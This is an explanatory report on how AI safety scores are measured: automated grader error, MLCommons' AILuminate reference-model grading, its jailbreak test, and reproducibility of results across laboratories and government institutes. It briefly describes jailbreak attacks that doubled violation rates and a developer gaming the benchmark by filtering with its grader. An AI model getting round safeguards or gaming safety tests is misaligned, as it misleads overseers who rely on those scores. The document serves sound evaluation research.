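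The type of request explains part of this. Copyright requests made up a quarter of the total, and their rate varied by 39.6 points across the 12 versions. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. Models that respond differently to copyright requests would therefore need different corrections. Measuring m and f separately for each category might fix much of the problem, but every extra category needs its own labelled responses. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment does not show which instruction was closest to the truth.

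The medical test in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* had a similar result. The two graders, GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 5, agreed on 67% of 3,534 responses. Nano alone marked 1,147 as unsafe, and Sonnet alone marked 15. Overall, nano's unsafe rate was 32 points higher than Sonnet's, but the gap was 54 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and less than 5 for Grok 4.3.

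Human labels confirm that a grader's accuracy depends on the model being graded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 responses that an automated grader had marked as harmful, and people judged 5,205 of them harmless. The study then tested four other graders on a balanced selection of these responses. One was right 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of the time on a larger Gemma model's answers. The title's comparison with a coin flip applies only to this difficult material, because the selection left out the obvious refusals that the first grader had passed, and those would make up most of an ordinary safety test.

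A vote among graders does not reliably solve the problem. In the same study, graders sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compares five graders with human votes on 4,000 pairs of answers. The two best graders each ranked about one in 18 pairs of AI systems in the opposite order from the human votes, while the majority vote of all five did so for one in nine.

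A grader may also favour models from its own company, which would give those models a higher false-safe rate. In a 50-dialogue test from *ProactBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 came first when GPT-5.4 was the grader, but Qwen3.5 came first when graders from Anthropic and Moonshot scored the same responses. GPT-5.5 led on one narrower measure under all three graders. Ayyagari found that only Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself above a Qwen model, and three Claude graders preferred Qwen. But a length limit cut off some answers, and the graders may have treated those differently. Neither result proves favouritism, because neither study had human labels for these comparisons. A laboratory with labelled responses from both companies' models could check directly whether the grader missed more violations by models from its own company.

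The frozen set also goes out of date. *PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged grader can agree less with people as the material it grades changes. The grader's scores on the old responses would stay the same, so the frozen set would not reveal the drop in agreement. The laboratory therefore needs newly labelled responses from each generation of models as well as the frozen set.

### Correcting scores or grading again

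Some grader changes have little effect. *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how AI models for robots understand and respond to risk, had Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash regrade five models' responses already scored by GPT-5. No score changed by more than 1.5 points. All the graders had the same reference answers and detailed criteria, which probably helped. Farrow and colleagues found that three graders differed less when they used more specific criteria. But specific criteria can miss errors their writers did not anticipate. In one of Farrow's examples, an answer with a hundredfold dosage error scored about the same as the safe version. Two graders can agree closely because their criteria don't require them to check the dose.

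Changes to a grader's instructions need as much care as changes to its model. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant details to a safety policy, such as version numbers, changed 2.5% to 10.5% of graders' verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) treats a substantially rewritten grading prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own tests.

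A laboratory that has kept its responses can usually avoid the correction by having the new grader score all of them. At the price in Li's study, about 0.16 cents per response, regrading 100,000 responses would cost around $156. The choice depends on what has changed and what the laboratory has kept:

| Situation | What the laboratory can do |
|---|---|
| New grader, with similar error rates for all models | Correct the old and new scores using the frozen set |
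| New grader, with error rates that vary by model or category | Grade all stored responses again, and correct each group separately |
| Old grader withdrawn before running on the frozen set | Grade all stored responses again |
| New definition of a violation | Have experts relabel the frozen set, then grade all stored responses again |
| Old responses deleted | Correct the old scores, if the old grader's error rates are known |

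Outsiders can check any of this only if the developer publishes the details. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, developers should report the grading model and any modifications to it, how it graded the responses, and whether they compared its grades with those of people or other graders. To correct a score from a benchmark such as AILuminate, which also relies on automated grading, readers would need the grader's error rates as well.

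Even after a complete regrade, the scores contain the new grader's errors. If the grader misses 10% of the violations in one company's responses and 30% in another's, two models with the same true violation rate will get different scores. To detect this, the laboratory will need expert labels for both companies' responses.

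## AILuminate: grading safety against reference models

AILuminate is meant to make safety scores comparable by having one organisation, MLCommons, test every system with the same prompts and the same grader. MLCommons is a non-profit consortium that grew out of a project for benchmarking the speed of AI systems. It divides each system's violation rate by that of a reference system and converts the result into one of five grades. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which tests general-purpose chatbots with single prompts.

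The English test covers 12 hazard categories, from violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons to defamation and specialised advice. Its less direct prompts add only a simple pretext, such as a claim to be a safety researcher. MLCommons drew a practice set and an official set at random from the same pool, each with 1,000 prompts per category. Developers can obtain the practice prompts, but MLCommons keeps the official ones secret so that nobody can tune a model to them.

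The grader combines several language models. MLCommons trained some of them on responses that three people had each labelled, using the majority label for each response. It keeps the models and the rule for combining them secret, because a developer who had the grader could use it as a filter in a product and get a perfect score without making the product perfectly safe.

If S is the percentage of a system's responses that the grader marks as violating, the relative score is

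$$S^* = \frac{S(\text{system})}{S(\text{reference})}$$

and the grades are:

| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | S no more than 0.1% |
| Very Good | S* no more than 0.5 |
| Good | S* between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | S* from 1.5 up to 3 |
| Poor | S* of 3 or more |

Only the Excellent grade is an absolute standard, allowing 12 violations in the 12,000 official prompts. MLCommons also grades each category separately, but every response counts equally towards the overall score. For example, financial advice without a disclaimer is a violation even if the advice is sound, and it counts as much as instructions for making nerve gas.

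MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists English grades for 15 systems. None was Excellent, four were Very Good (including two Claude 3.5 models), eight were Good, two were Fair and one was Poor. The systems date from about 2024, so the grades are weak evidence about current models. Ministral 8B and Mistral Large each rose from Fair to Good when MLCommons tested them with a filter on their output.

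A model's grade in one language does not carry over to another. In English, Google's Gemma 2 9b received a grade of Very Good and the filtered Mistral Large received Good. In the French edition of MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, their grades are reversed.

### The second-best small model

The reference comes from what MLCommons calls accessible systems, which have fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. MLCommons takes the two that score best on the test and uses the worse of their scores as the overall reference. If the best model violates the policy on 8% of prompts and the second-best on 18%, the reference score is 18%. Within each category, MLCommons again uses the worse of the two models' scores, which may come from either model.

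This rule guarantees that at least two accessible systems get Good or better, since the second-best has a ratio of exactly 1. It also prevents a single unusual model from setting the reference. The test does not measure usefulness, so one small model that refused nearly everything could otherwise set it close to zero.

Using the best accessible model as the reference instead would have changed many of the grades. Gemma 2 9b is small enough to count as accessible, and its grade of Very Good means that its violation rate was at most half the reference's. With Gemma as the reference, the ratio of every other system's violation rate to the reference's would have at least doubled, and the second-best accessible model would have been graded Fair or Poor.

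The reference's own violation rates are high. MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)* shows the grade boundaries for each category as percentages, and dividing the boundary for Poor by three gives the reference's measured rate. That rate was 11.1% for hate and 24.4% for indiscriminate weapons. A system could therefore fail 36% of the weapons prompts, as measured by this grader, and still get a Good for that category. MLCommons warns that Good means about as safe as the reference, not free of risk.

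Grades become lenient when the reference does much worse, as in a draft Chinese version. The grade boundaries in MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble* imply that the reference failed between 32% and 60% of the prompts, depending on the category. In nine of the 12 categories, three times the reference's rate is more than 100%, so no system can be graded Poor. A system that failed 89% of the weapons prompts would be graded Good in that category. MLCommons gave none of the 15 systems in this version an overall grade of Poor, but this is weak evidence that they were safe.

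### Whether the grader's errors cancel

Ghosh and colleagues think grader error is the largest source of uncertainty in the scores. Sampling error is small by comparison, since with 12,000 independent prompts a rate of 18% has a standard error of only 0.35 percentage points. They designed the grader to miss as few violations as possible, so it has a high false-unsafe rate. They argue that this does little harm to the grades because the reference's score contains the same bias.

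Suppose that a system's true violation rate is 0.5% and the reference's is 2%. The true ratio is 0.25, which is Very Good. Now suppose that the grader misses no violations but marks 2% of safe responses as violating. The measured rates are

$$S(\text{system}) = 0.5\% + 0.02 \times 99.5\% = 2.49\%$$

$$S(\text{reference}) = 2\% + 0.02 \times 98\% = 3.96\%$$

The measured ratio is 0.63, and the system's grade falls to Good.

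The false alarms added about two percentage points to both rates. Subtracting one rate from the other nearly cancels them, giving a difference of 1.47 points instead of 1.5, but dividing does not. Dividing cancels errors that multiply both rates by the same factor. A grader that raised no false alarms but missed 40% of violations would report 0.3% and 1.2%. The ratio would still be exactly right, at 0.25, but the difference would shrink to 0.9 points. Ratios therefore suit a grader that misses violations, but MLCommons deliberately built one that tends to raise false alarms.

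With the same grader and reference, other systems would get these results:

| True violation rate | True ratio | Correct grade | Measured ratio | Measured grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Excellent | 0.51 | Good |
| 0.5% | 0.25 | Very Good | 0.63 | Good |
| 2% | 1 | Good | 1 | Good |
| 6% | 3 | Poor | 1.99 | Fair |

False alarms move every ratio closer to 1. They can also make a grade of Excellent impossible to earn, because a perfectly safe system's measured unsafe rate equals the grader's false-unsafe rate, which here is 20 times the limit for Excellent.

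How far this affects version 1.0 depends on how large the false-unsafe rate f is compared with the reference's measured rate. If r is the true ratio and the grader has the same error rates for both systems, the measured ratio is

$$S^* = r + (1-r)\,\frac{f}{S(\text{reference})}$$

In the example, f is about half of the reference's measured rate, which the English results suggest is close to the worst case. Four systems had measured rates of at most half the reference's, and even a perfectly safe system's measured rate cannot be below f. If the reference's measured rate is 18%, close to the average across the English categories, and f is 2%, a true ratio of 0.25 becomes 0.33 and the grade is still correct. If f is 6%, the same true ratio becomes 0.50, which is on the boundary. So the designers' claim may be roughly true of version 1.0. It will become less true as models get safer unless the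 grader also improves, because the reference's rate will fall while the false alarms remain.

A second reference would solve more of the problem, just as octane testers compare a fuel with two blends. Suppose experts establish that another reference model has a true rate of 6%, which this grader would report as 7.88%. The system's true rate is then

$$2\% + (6\% - 2\%) \times \frac{2.49 - 3.96}{7.88 - 3.96} = 0.5\%$$

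This cancels both kinds of grader error without anyone having to measure them. It still requires the grader to treat all three models alike, which Zhang's grader did not do.

### A reference that moves

MLCommons intends to change the reference as better small models appear. Suppose a system and the reference both have measured violation rates of 1%, so the system is graded Good. If a new reference has a rate of 0.6%, the unchanged system's violation rate is 1.67 times the reference's, and its grade drops to Fair. Even a system that had improved from 1% to 0.95% would drop to Fair.

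Ghosh and colleagues want the grades to show how a system compares with the best accessible systems at the time, and they expect an improving reference to raise the standard of safety over time. Such grades help a company choose between current products but are less useful for judging whether AI systems are getting safer. If every system halved its violation rate, including the reference, all the relative grades would stay the same, much as comparing prototype kilograms could not reveal a loss of mass they all shared.

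MLCommons could answer that question by permanently archiving the old reference model and testing it again alongside the new one. The unchanged system would still have a ratio of 1 to the old model, and the new reference would have a ratio of 0.6. But an archived reference gradually stops being helpful to buyers, because once most systems violate the policy a tenth as often as the old model does, nearly all of them are graded Very Good. MLCommons could publish both ratios, which would require testing one more model in each round.

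The grade boundaries have also moved. AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024) describes an earlier scale with boundaries at two and four times the reference's rate. A system with 1.8 times the reference's rate would have been in the middle band then but would be below the middle now. MLCommons requires developers who publish a result to give the version number, and to describe results from retired versions as obsolete and unsuitable for safety decisions.

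In June 2026 MLCommons still listed its safety test as version 1.0, though its *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* calls the English and French test 1.1. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that 109 models had been tested across the family of benchmarks.

### The jailbreak version

In October 2025 MLCommons released a draft test of *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) tested 39 text systems on 1,200 ordinary prompts from the practice set and then on attack versions of the same prompts. On average, the share of safe responses fell from 79.9% to 60.1%, so the violation rate roughly doubled. All 39 systems scored worse under attack, and 35 received a lower grade. Of those, 29 dropped by one grade and six by two.

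For its test under attack, MLCommons used only open-weight models and did not name them in the results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) mentions that several frontier models got good grades on the ordinary test, then says that safety fell under attack for all models tested. Readers could easily conclude that the same frontier models had taken both tests.

The grades in the jailbreak test are not on the same scale as those in version 1.0, even though the boundaries are again 0.5, 1.5 and 3, because both the reference and the grader changed. The new reference was a single small model, chosen partly for its good general performance. The new grader was one language model with detailed instructions. It replaced a combination of models, some of which could not process the longer attack prompts.

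Within the jailbreak test, however, keeping the reference fixed was useful. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* uses the same grade boundaries for ordinary prompts and for attacks, and they imply a reference rate of 15.4%. The average system's ratio to that rate therefore rose from 1.3 on ordinary prompts to 2.6 under attack, which lowered its grade from Good to Fair. If MLCommons had divided the attack scores by the reference's own score under attack, and that score had also doubled, the average ratio would have stayed at 1.3 and the grades would not have shown the effect of the attacks.

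The new grader's error rates are large. On a set of 921 items with known answers, it passed 17.1% of the violating responses and marked 29.7% of the safe ones as violating. Goel and colleagues label these results "false non-violating" and "false violating" without defining what they are percentages of, but the figures for two of the graders they rejected rule out the other readings. One had rates of 84.8% and 1.3%, and the other had 11.4% and 75.9%. If these were shares of all the items, at least 84.8% of the set would be violating and at least 75.9% safe, which is impossible. If they were shares of each grader's "non-violating" and "violating" verdicts, the first grader's rates would mean that at least 84.8% of the items were violating and the second's that at most 24.1% were, which is also impossible.

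The second rate, 29.7%, cannot apply to ordinary prompts. If the grader marked that share of safe responses as violating, even a perfect system would have a violation rate of 29.7%, yet the reference scored 15.4% and the average system 20.1%. Goel and colleagues had altered the 921 items with the attack techniques, so the grader probably raises more false alarms on responses to attack prompts than to ordinary ones.

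If so, the grader caused part of the measured fall in safety. Correcting the average violation rate under attack, 39.9%, with the published error rates gives a true rate of about 19%. The false-unsafe rate on ordinary prompts is unknown, but if it were 10%, and the false-safe rate matched the published one, the true violation rate on ordinary prompts would be about 14%. The attacks would then have raised the true rate by five percentage points, instead of the measured 20. This is a rough illustration, since the safe responses in the 921 items may have been harder to judge than those in the full test. Using the same grader for both runs did not make them comparable. MLCommons would need human labels from each run to find out how much the attacks changed the true violation rate.

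MLCommons describes the error rates as "not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions". It planned a full version for early 2026. In February MLCommons (2026) published a new method for classifying attacks, but its website still listed the draft in June.

### Open weights as a reference object

A small open-weight model is a better reference than a platinum cylinder in one respect, because every laboratory can store an exact copy. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 15 billion parameters takes up only about 30 gigabytes.

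But the weights are only part of the system that answers the prompts. MLCommons defines a system under test as the complete, fixed set-up between the prompt and the response, including any filters, standing instructions and settings. If anything that affects this process changes, MLCommons treats the result as a different system. A laboratory that wants to preserve a reference would have to preserve all of this:

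| Part of the reference | What a laboratory can copy | What can still vary |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact file | Another laboratory may run a compressed version |
| Instructions and prompt format | The exact text | New software may insert its own defaults |
| Randomness and length limits | The settings | Random choices differ between runs unless the software can repeat them |
| Serving software | The program and its libraries | Old versions may not run on new machines |
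| Processors | The make and model | The order of calculations, and so the rounding |

Compression is common enough to appear in AILuminate's own results. One English entry is Llama 3.1 8b "FP8", a version that uses numbers rounded to eight bits. A laboratory that archived the 16-bit version under the same name would have a slightly different reference.

Rounding can change a language model's output even when the weights are identical. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them from left to right, each sum rounds back to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. Different processors and programs may add the long sums inside a model in different orders. The discrepancies are tiny, but when two words are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model produces, even with randomness turned off, and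 every later word depends on that one.

Changing a few words in a refusal often leaves it a refusal, so the effect on the violation rate may be small. A laboratory can measure the effect by running the reference model on two set-ups and comparing the rates. Before retiring an old machine, it should make the same comparison between that machine and its replacement. Goel and colleagues recommend recording the processor type, driver, software libraries and settings for every run, along with checksums of the prompts and responses. If a later laboratory gets a different rate, it may be able to use those records to find out why.

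An outsider with a perfect copy of the reference model still could not reproduce its AILuminate score, because MLCommons keeps the official prompts and the grader secret. Anyone tracing a grade back to the reference has to rely on MLCommons for both. An outside laboratory could archive the model with the practice prompts and an open grader, but it would then be maintaining a separate scale.

Hosted models are much less suitable as references. MLCommons tested nine of the 15 English systems through an API, an online connection to a model that runs on a company's computers. A dated name such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20241022 identifies a version, but outsiders cannot compute a checksum for it or see whether the company has changed the filters around it. MLCommons forbids developers from advertising a grade for a system whose weights, instructions or safety features differ from those of the tested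 version, and it relies partly on the developers' own declarations to enforce this.

Statistical tests can detect some replacements. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed 192 models' answers to eight safety benchmarks, using a method that estimates the properties of each question as well as those of each model. They report that the method can detect when a company has changed the model behind an API. A laboratory that detected such a change would know to stop using the hosted model as a reference, but it could not test the old model on new prompts, just as Clarke could not remeasure the damaged Toise of Peru.

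## The same model tested by different laboratories

Two laboratories with identical copies of a model can give it very different scores. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Meta's open-weight model LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% with one testing program and 48.8% with another. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) cite the case in *Every Eval Ever*, which introduces a public database of AI test results in a common format.

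Like most tests for which such comparisons exist, MMLU measures capability, meaning how often a model answers correctly. Safety tests run on similar software, so they can have the same faults. Those faults could affect a violation rate more or less than they affect a capability score.

### Rerunning published tests

Batzner and colleagues reran part of HELM, a collection of tests for which Stanford University publishes individual answers as well as scores. They ran 14 tests on each of three open models with about seven billion parameters (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B), then compared the mark for each item with the published one.

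Three of the 42 comparisons failed completely, all on Entity-Matching, the task of judging whether two shop listings describe the same product. Both sides used the same source files, the same recipe and the same random seed. Each had 1,000 questions, numbered the same way, but not one question was the same. A newer version of pandas, a widely used data library, put the rows of a table in a different order, and the recipe chose questions by position in the table.

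Among the other 39 comparisons, the largest disagreement was for Pythia on a reasoning test. In the published run, each of its answers began with a line break. The recipe treated a line break as the end of the answer, so the software recorded every answer as empty and scored it zero. The rerun, which used different software to run the model, produced actual answers and got a few marks. In a safety test, this fault would make the model look safe, because an empty response doesn't violate any rules.

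On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the marks agreed for all three models. The recipe for this test has the model choose its words partly at random, so even a perfect rerun would give some different marks. If a model has a probability p of getting an item right, two independent runs give it the same mark with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which is 92% when p is 4%. Random disagreements like these largely cancel out in the total score. But the published records had kept one answer per question and the rerun kept five, so chance may not be the whole explanation. Some smaller disagreements on other tests, mostly in Pythia's answers, remained unexplained because the records did not include enough detail about the software and hardware.

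### Scores without settings

Readers usually have much less information about how a model was tested. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, checked whether published results gave two basic settings, the temperature and the maximum response length. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 4,975 of 5,079 results (98%) lacked at least one of them. For 180 combinations of model and test that both the model's developer and an outsider had reported, the developers gave none of the settings and the outsiders gave about 17% of them.

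Scores may agree even when their settings are missing. At least two organisations had reported MMLU-Pro results for each of 166 models, and the audit flagged only six entries for differences above its 5% threshold. One was Llama 3.2, with 20.9% from Hugging Face and 61.8% from Arcadia Impact. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes and the entry does not specify one, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

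Across the whole database, 98.2% of the combinations of model and test had only one reporter, so there was nothing to compare. Among the combinations with more than one reporter, the audit flagged differences in 7%. The share rises to 52% if only the 181 groups of results that share a metric are counted. The threshold for flagging a difference also ignores sampling error. The audit is therefore better evidence of poor documentation than of how often laboratories disagree.

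### Joint tests by governments

In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) identifies three joint testing exercises that the network had published by October 2026.

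In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (2024) gives these scores:

| Institute | GSM8K (%) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score, %) | Prompting on SQuAD2.0 |
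|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later 96.2 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

Singapore's first GSM8K score was 6.5 points below the American one. The institutes shared their code and transcripts and found that they extracted the final answers differently and set different limits on response length. After they aligned both, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. A length limit could also distort a safety test, since it might cut off a response before the model reached the harmful part.

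The 9.4-point gap on SQuAD2.0 had a different cause. The institutes had deliberately written different prompts. The British used basic instructions, while the Americans spent extra time improving theirs. Debugging could not remove the gap because nobody had made a mistake, and the two scores measure the model's performance under different instructions.

The second exercise, in February 2025, was about safety. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages. The 699 English prompts covered privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, and 400 came from AILuminate. Native speakers at the institutes checked the translations and labelled the responses. The rate of acceptable responses in every language was within about 10 to 15% of the English result.

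Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin, using the same settings but slightly different computing environments. This came close to testing whether safety scores are reproducible, but the executive summary gives no figures for how well their results matched Singapore's, and the main findings come from a single run in each language. The exercise is also weak evidence about differences between languages, because each language had its own translators and human graders. Stricter graders in one country would make the models look less safe in that country's language.

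The third exercise, in July 2025, tested *agents*, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two parts. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore ran two unnamed models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The first model passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the second passed 14% to 35%. Two automated graders disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 41% of the tasks.

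These pass rates depend partly on whether the tools worked. For harmless but ambiguous requests, an agent could fail by leaking information, refusing, or being technically unable to finish the task. A laboratory with a badly translated tool could therefore report a lower pass rate for the same model even if it was no less safe.

In the cybersecurity part, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two other models, E and F, on two sets of hacking challenges. They agreed on a baseline with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens (word fragments) and access to two programming tools. Each institute then varied some settings. Raising the temperature lowered Model E's success rate but hardly affected Model F's.

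A likely reason is that the institutes had also used two other settings to limit Model F, but not Model E, to its more probable words. The same temperature therefore allowed different amounts of randomness in the two models. Another laboratory that copied only the temperature could get a different result for Model F.

The exercise was not designed to measure differences between laboratories. The statistical model Seah and colleagues chose had terms for the test, the AI model and the settings, but not for the institute that ran the test. Because the institutes also varied different settings, an institute's own effect could have been mistaken for the effect of a setting. Comparing the three institutes' baseline runs would be the obvious way to separate the two effects.

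### Which conditions to fix

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators that builds on AI 800-2, a draft guide from NIST. Under this guidance, grading should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders for every model, but whether to use identical prompts and settings depends on the purpose of the test.

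Fixed prompts make it easier to tell what caused a difference in scores. If two models get the same prompts and one scores ten points higher, the tester cannot have caused the gap by working harder on one model's prompts. Fixed prompts are also cheaper and easier for another laboratory to copy, and they suit a company that will use the same instructions with whichever model it buys.

Tuned prompts are better for finding out what a model can do. A model that could help with a cyberattack may fail a test only because it used the wrong answer format, and the tester would then underestimate the danger. Attackers will adapt their prompts to the model, so the tester should too. But the score then depends on the tester's skill and budget, as the American result on SQuAD2.0 probably did. Two laboratories could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance how much tuning to do, such as 50 prompt variants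 per model.

Under the guidance, evaluators should also tune on one part of the test and report the score on another, because they might otherwise choose a prompt that happens to suit the scored questions. The suggested split is 70 to 80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the final score. On a test of 500 items, that would leave 100 to 150 for the final score. A violation rate of 4% would then have a standard error of 1.6 to 2 percentage points, so measuring rare violations precisely would require a much larger test.

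The guidance does not cover tests of safeguards or of *propensity*, which is how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. An ordinary violation rate belongs to one or both of these categories, so the guidance does not settle how to measure it. Its advice on tuning would also be hard to apply to safety tests. In a capability test, the aim of tuning is to get the highest score the model can reach. In a safety test, a developer could tune the standing instructions to prevent violations, while a red team (testers who act as attackers) could tune the prompts to cause them. Both could report their result as the violation rate of the same model.

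Laboratories could test the model under two sets of reference conditions. The first would represent ordinary use, with the developer's normal instructions, settings and filters. The second would represent an attack within stated limits, such as 20 attempts per request using a published list of methods. Laboratories would report the two rates separately, much as fuel laboratories report two octane numbers. For both, they would have to list every setting that affects the model's choice of words, because reporting temperature alone was not enough for Model F.

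### A proper comparison between laboratories

Suppose ten laboratories want to know how closely their safety scores agree. A coordinator would send each laboratory the same archived model, with a checksum, and the full protocol. The coordinator should also send the prompts themselves, because the laboratories in the Entity-Matching case had the same recipe but produced different questions.

Each laboratory would run the test several times. In the cybersecurity exercise, Model E both succeeded and failed at least once over ten attempts on 49% of one set of tasks, and Model F did so on 57%. Some runs should be on different days and after restarting the software, as Clarke set up his bars afresh for each new series.

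It would help to compare the laboratories' grading separately, by having them all grade the same stored responses. The laboratories could then generate their own responses and have the coordinator grade them all, so that any differences come from how they ran the model.

The laboratories should submit their results before seeing anyone else's. In the first joint exercise, the institutes looked for an error because their GSM8K scores disagreed. If Singapore's score had been close to the others by chance, they might not have noticed the error. When laboratories look for errors only in results that seem wrong, their scores agree more closely than their methods justify.

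The network's guidance carries a similar risk. It advises evaluators to check that their early results roughly match the developer's published scores, and to investigate large discrepancies. This could catch a badly installed model, but it also biases outside results towards the developer's. The guidance recommends doing this check on an exploratory set, which it suggests might have only two to five items. With five items, a model whose accuracy had fallen from 90% to 70% would still get at least four right more than half the time.

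The coordinator would then publish every laboratory's first result alongside any correction, as the network did for Singapore.

### Whether two results disagree

If two laboratories report scores x₁ and x₂ with standard uncertainties u₁ and u₂, and their errors are independent, the usual measure of disagreement is

$$z = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2}}$$

If two laboratories report scores of 4% and 7%, each with a standard uncertainty of 1 percentage point, the size of z is 3/√2, or about 2.1. Chance alone would produce a value at least this large about 3% of the time, so the laboratories probably disagree. But ten laboratories form 45 pairs, and about two of those would exceed the usual threshold of 1.96 by chance.

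When both laboratories use the same prompts, their errors are not independent. If the test contains unusually difficult prompts, both scores rise. This rise cancels out in the difference between the scores, but the formula still counts it as uncertainty. A *paired analysis* avoids this by comparing the results prompt by prompt.

Suppose each laboratory ran the same 500 prompts once and found 20 and 35 violations, which are rates of 4% and 7%:

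| | Second laboratory: violation | Second laboratory: safe |
|---|---|---|
| First laboratory: violation | 18 | 2 |
| First laboratory: safe | 17 | 463 |

The laboratories got the same result on 481 prompts, which therefore provide no evidence that one of them finds more violations than the other. On the remaining 19, only the first laboratory found a violation twice, and only the second did so 17 times. If neither tended to find more violations, these 19 should split about evenly. The paired version of z is

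$$\frac{17 - 2}{\sqrt{17 + 2}} \approx 3.4$$

and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

The British and American scores on GSM8K are a real example. Their stated uncertainties match the sampling error for the test's 1,319 questions, and the formula for independent results gives a z of about 2. But both institutes used the same questions, so the results are paired. The model got about 69 wrong in the British run and 47 in the American one. The paired z would be 4.7 if the 69 included all of the 47, and about 2 if there was no overlap. The published scores don't show how much the errors overlapped, so laboratories should publish the result for each question.

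NIST's AI 800-3, a guide to statistical methods for AI evaluation, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a test from *generalised accuracy*, the accuracy expected over all the questions of the same kind that the test might have included. A single score can represent either quantity, but the two have different uncertainties. The same distinction applies to violation rates.

Suppose a model violates the policy half the time on 50 of 500 prompts and never on the others. Its violation rate on the test is 5%, and the standard uncertainties in percentage points are:

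| Quantity | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Rate on these 500 prompts | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Rate on all prompts of this kind | 0.97 | 0.71 |

More runs keep reducing the uncertainty in the first row, but they cannot bring it below 0.67 in the second, because the 500 prompts are only a sample.

If two laboratories average ten runs each and get 4.5% and 5.5%, z is 3.2 with the uncertainties in the first row and 1 with those in the second. Both laboratories used the same 500 prompts, so the first row applies, and a z of 3.2 means they almost certainly ran or graded the test differently. Someone who wants to know how the model will behave on new prompts needs the second row.

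Comparing many laboratories also gives an estimate of uncertainty that no laboratory can calculate alone. Suppose five laboratories test the same model and report 3.1%, 4.0%, 4.4%, 5.2% and 6.8%, each with a stated uncertainty of 0.4 points. The standard deviation of the five results is 1.4 points, so most of the spread comes from differences between laboratories. If two of these laboratories each tested a different developer's model, the difference between the scores would have a standard uncertainty of about 2 points, so scores of 2% and 4% would not be good evidence that one model was safer.

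The coordinator should therefore send out at least two models. If one laboratory's results are 2 points too high for both models, the laboratory can probably subtract 2 from its other scores. If they are too high for only one, no single correction will work.

### Who could keep the reference

Somebody would have to store the reference models, prompts and grader, organise the comparisons and publish the results. Several organisations already do part of this work:

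| Organisation | Current role | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The international network | Joint exercises and guidance | No central laboratory like BIPM's |
| National metrology institutes | Physical standards and comparisons between laboratories | AI behaviour is outside most of their work |
| CAISI, part of NIST | AI evaluations, test software and guidance | Belongs to one government |
| MLCommons | Secret prompts, a grader and reference models for AILuminate | AI developers are among its members |
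| Auditors hired by AI companies | Promised under a White House accord | Each would work for the company it audits |

The network is the natural organiser of comparisons, since its members have already tested models together. But Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise after the one in July 2025, in which the United States did not take part. Its members also have unequal roles. The institutes that led each exercise ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises, although the published reports may leave out some of their work.

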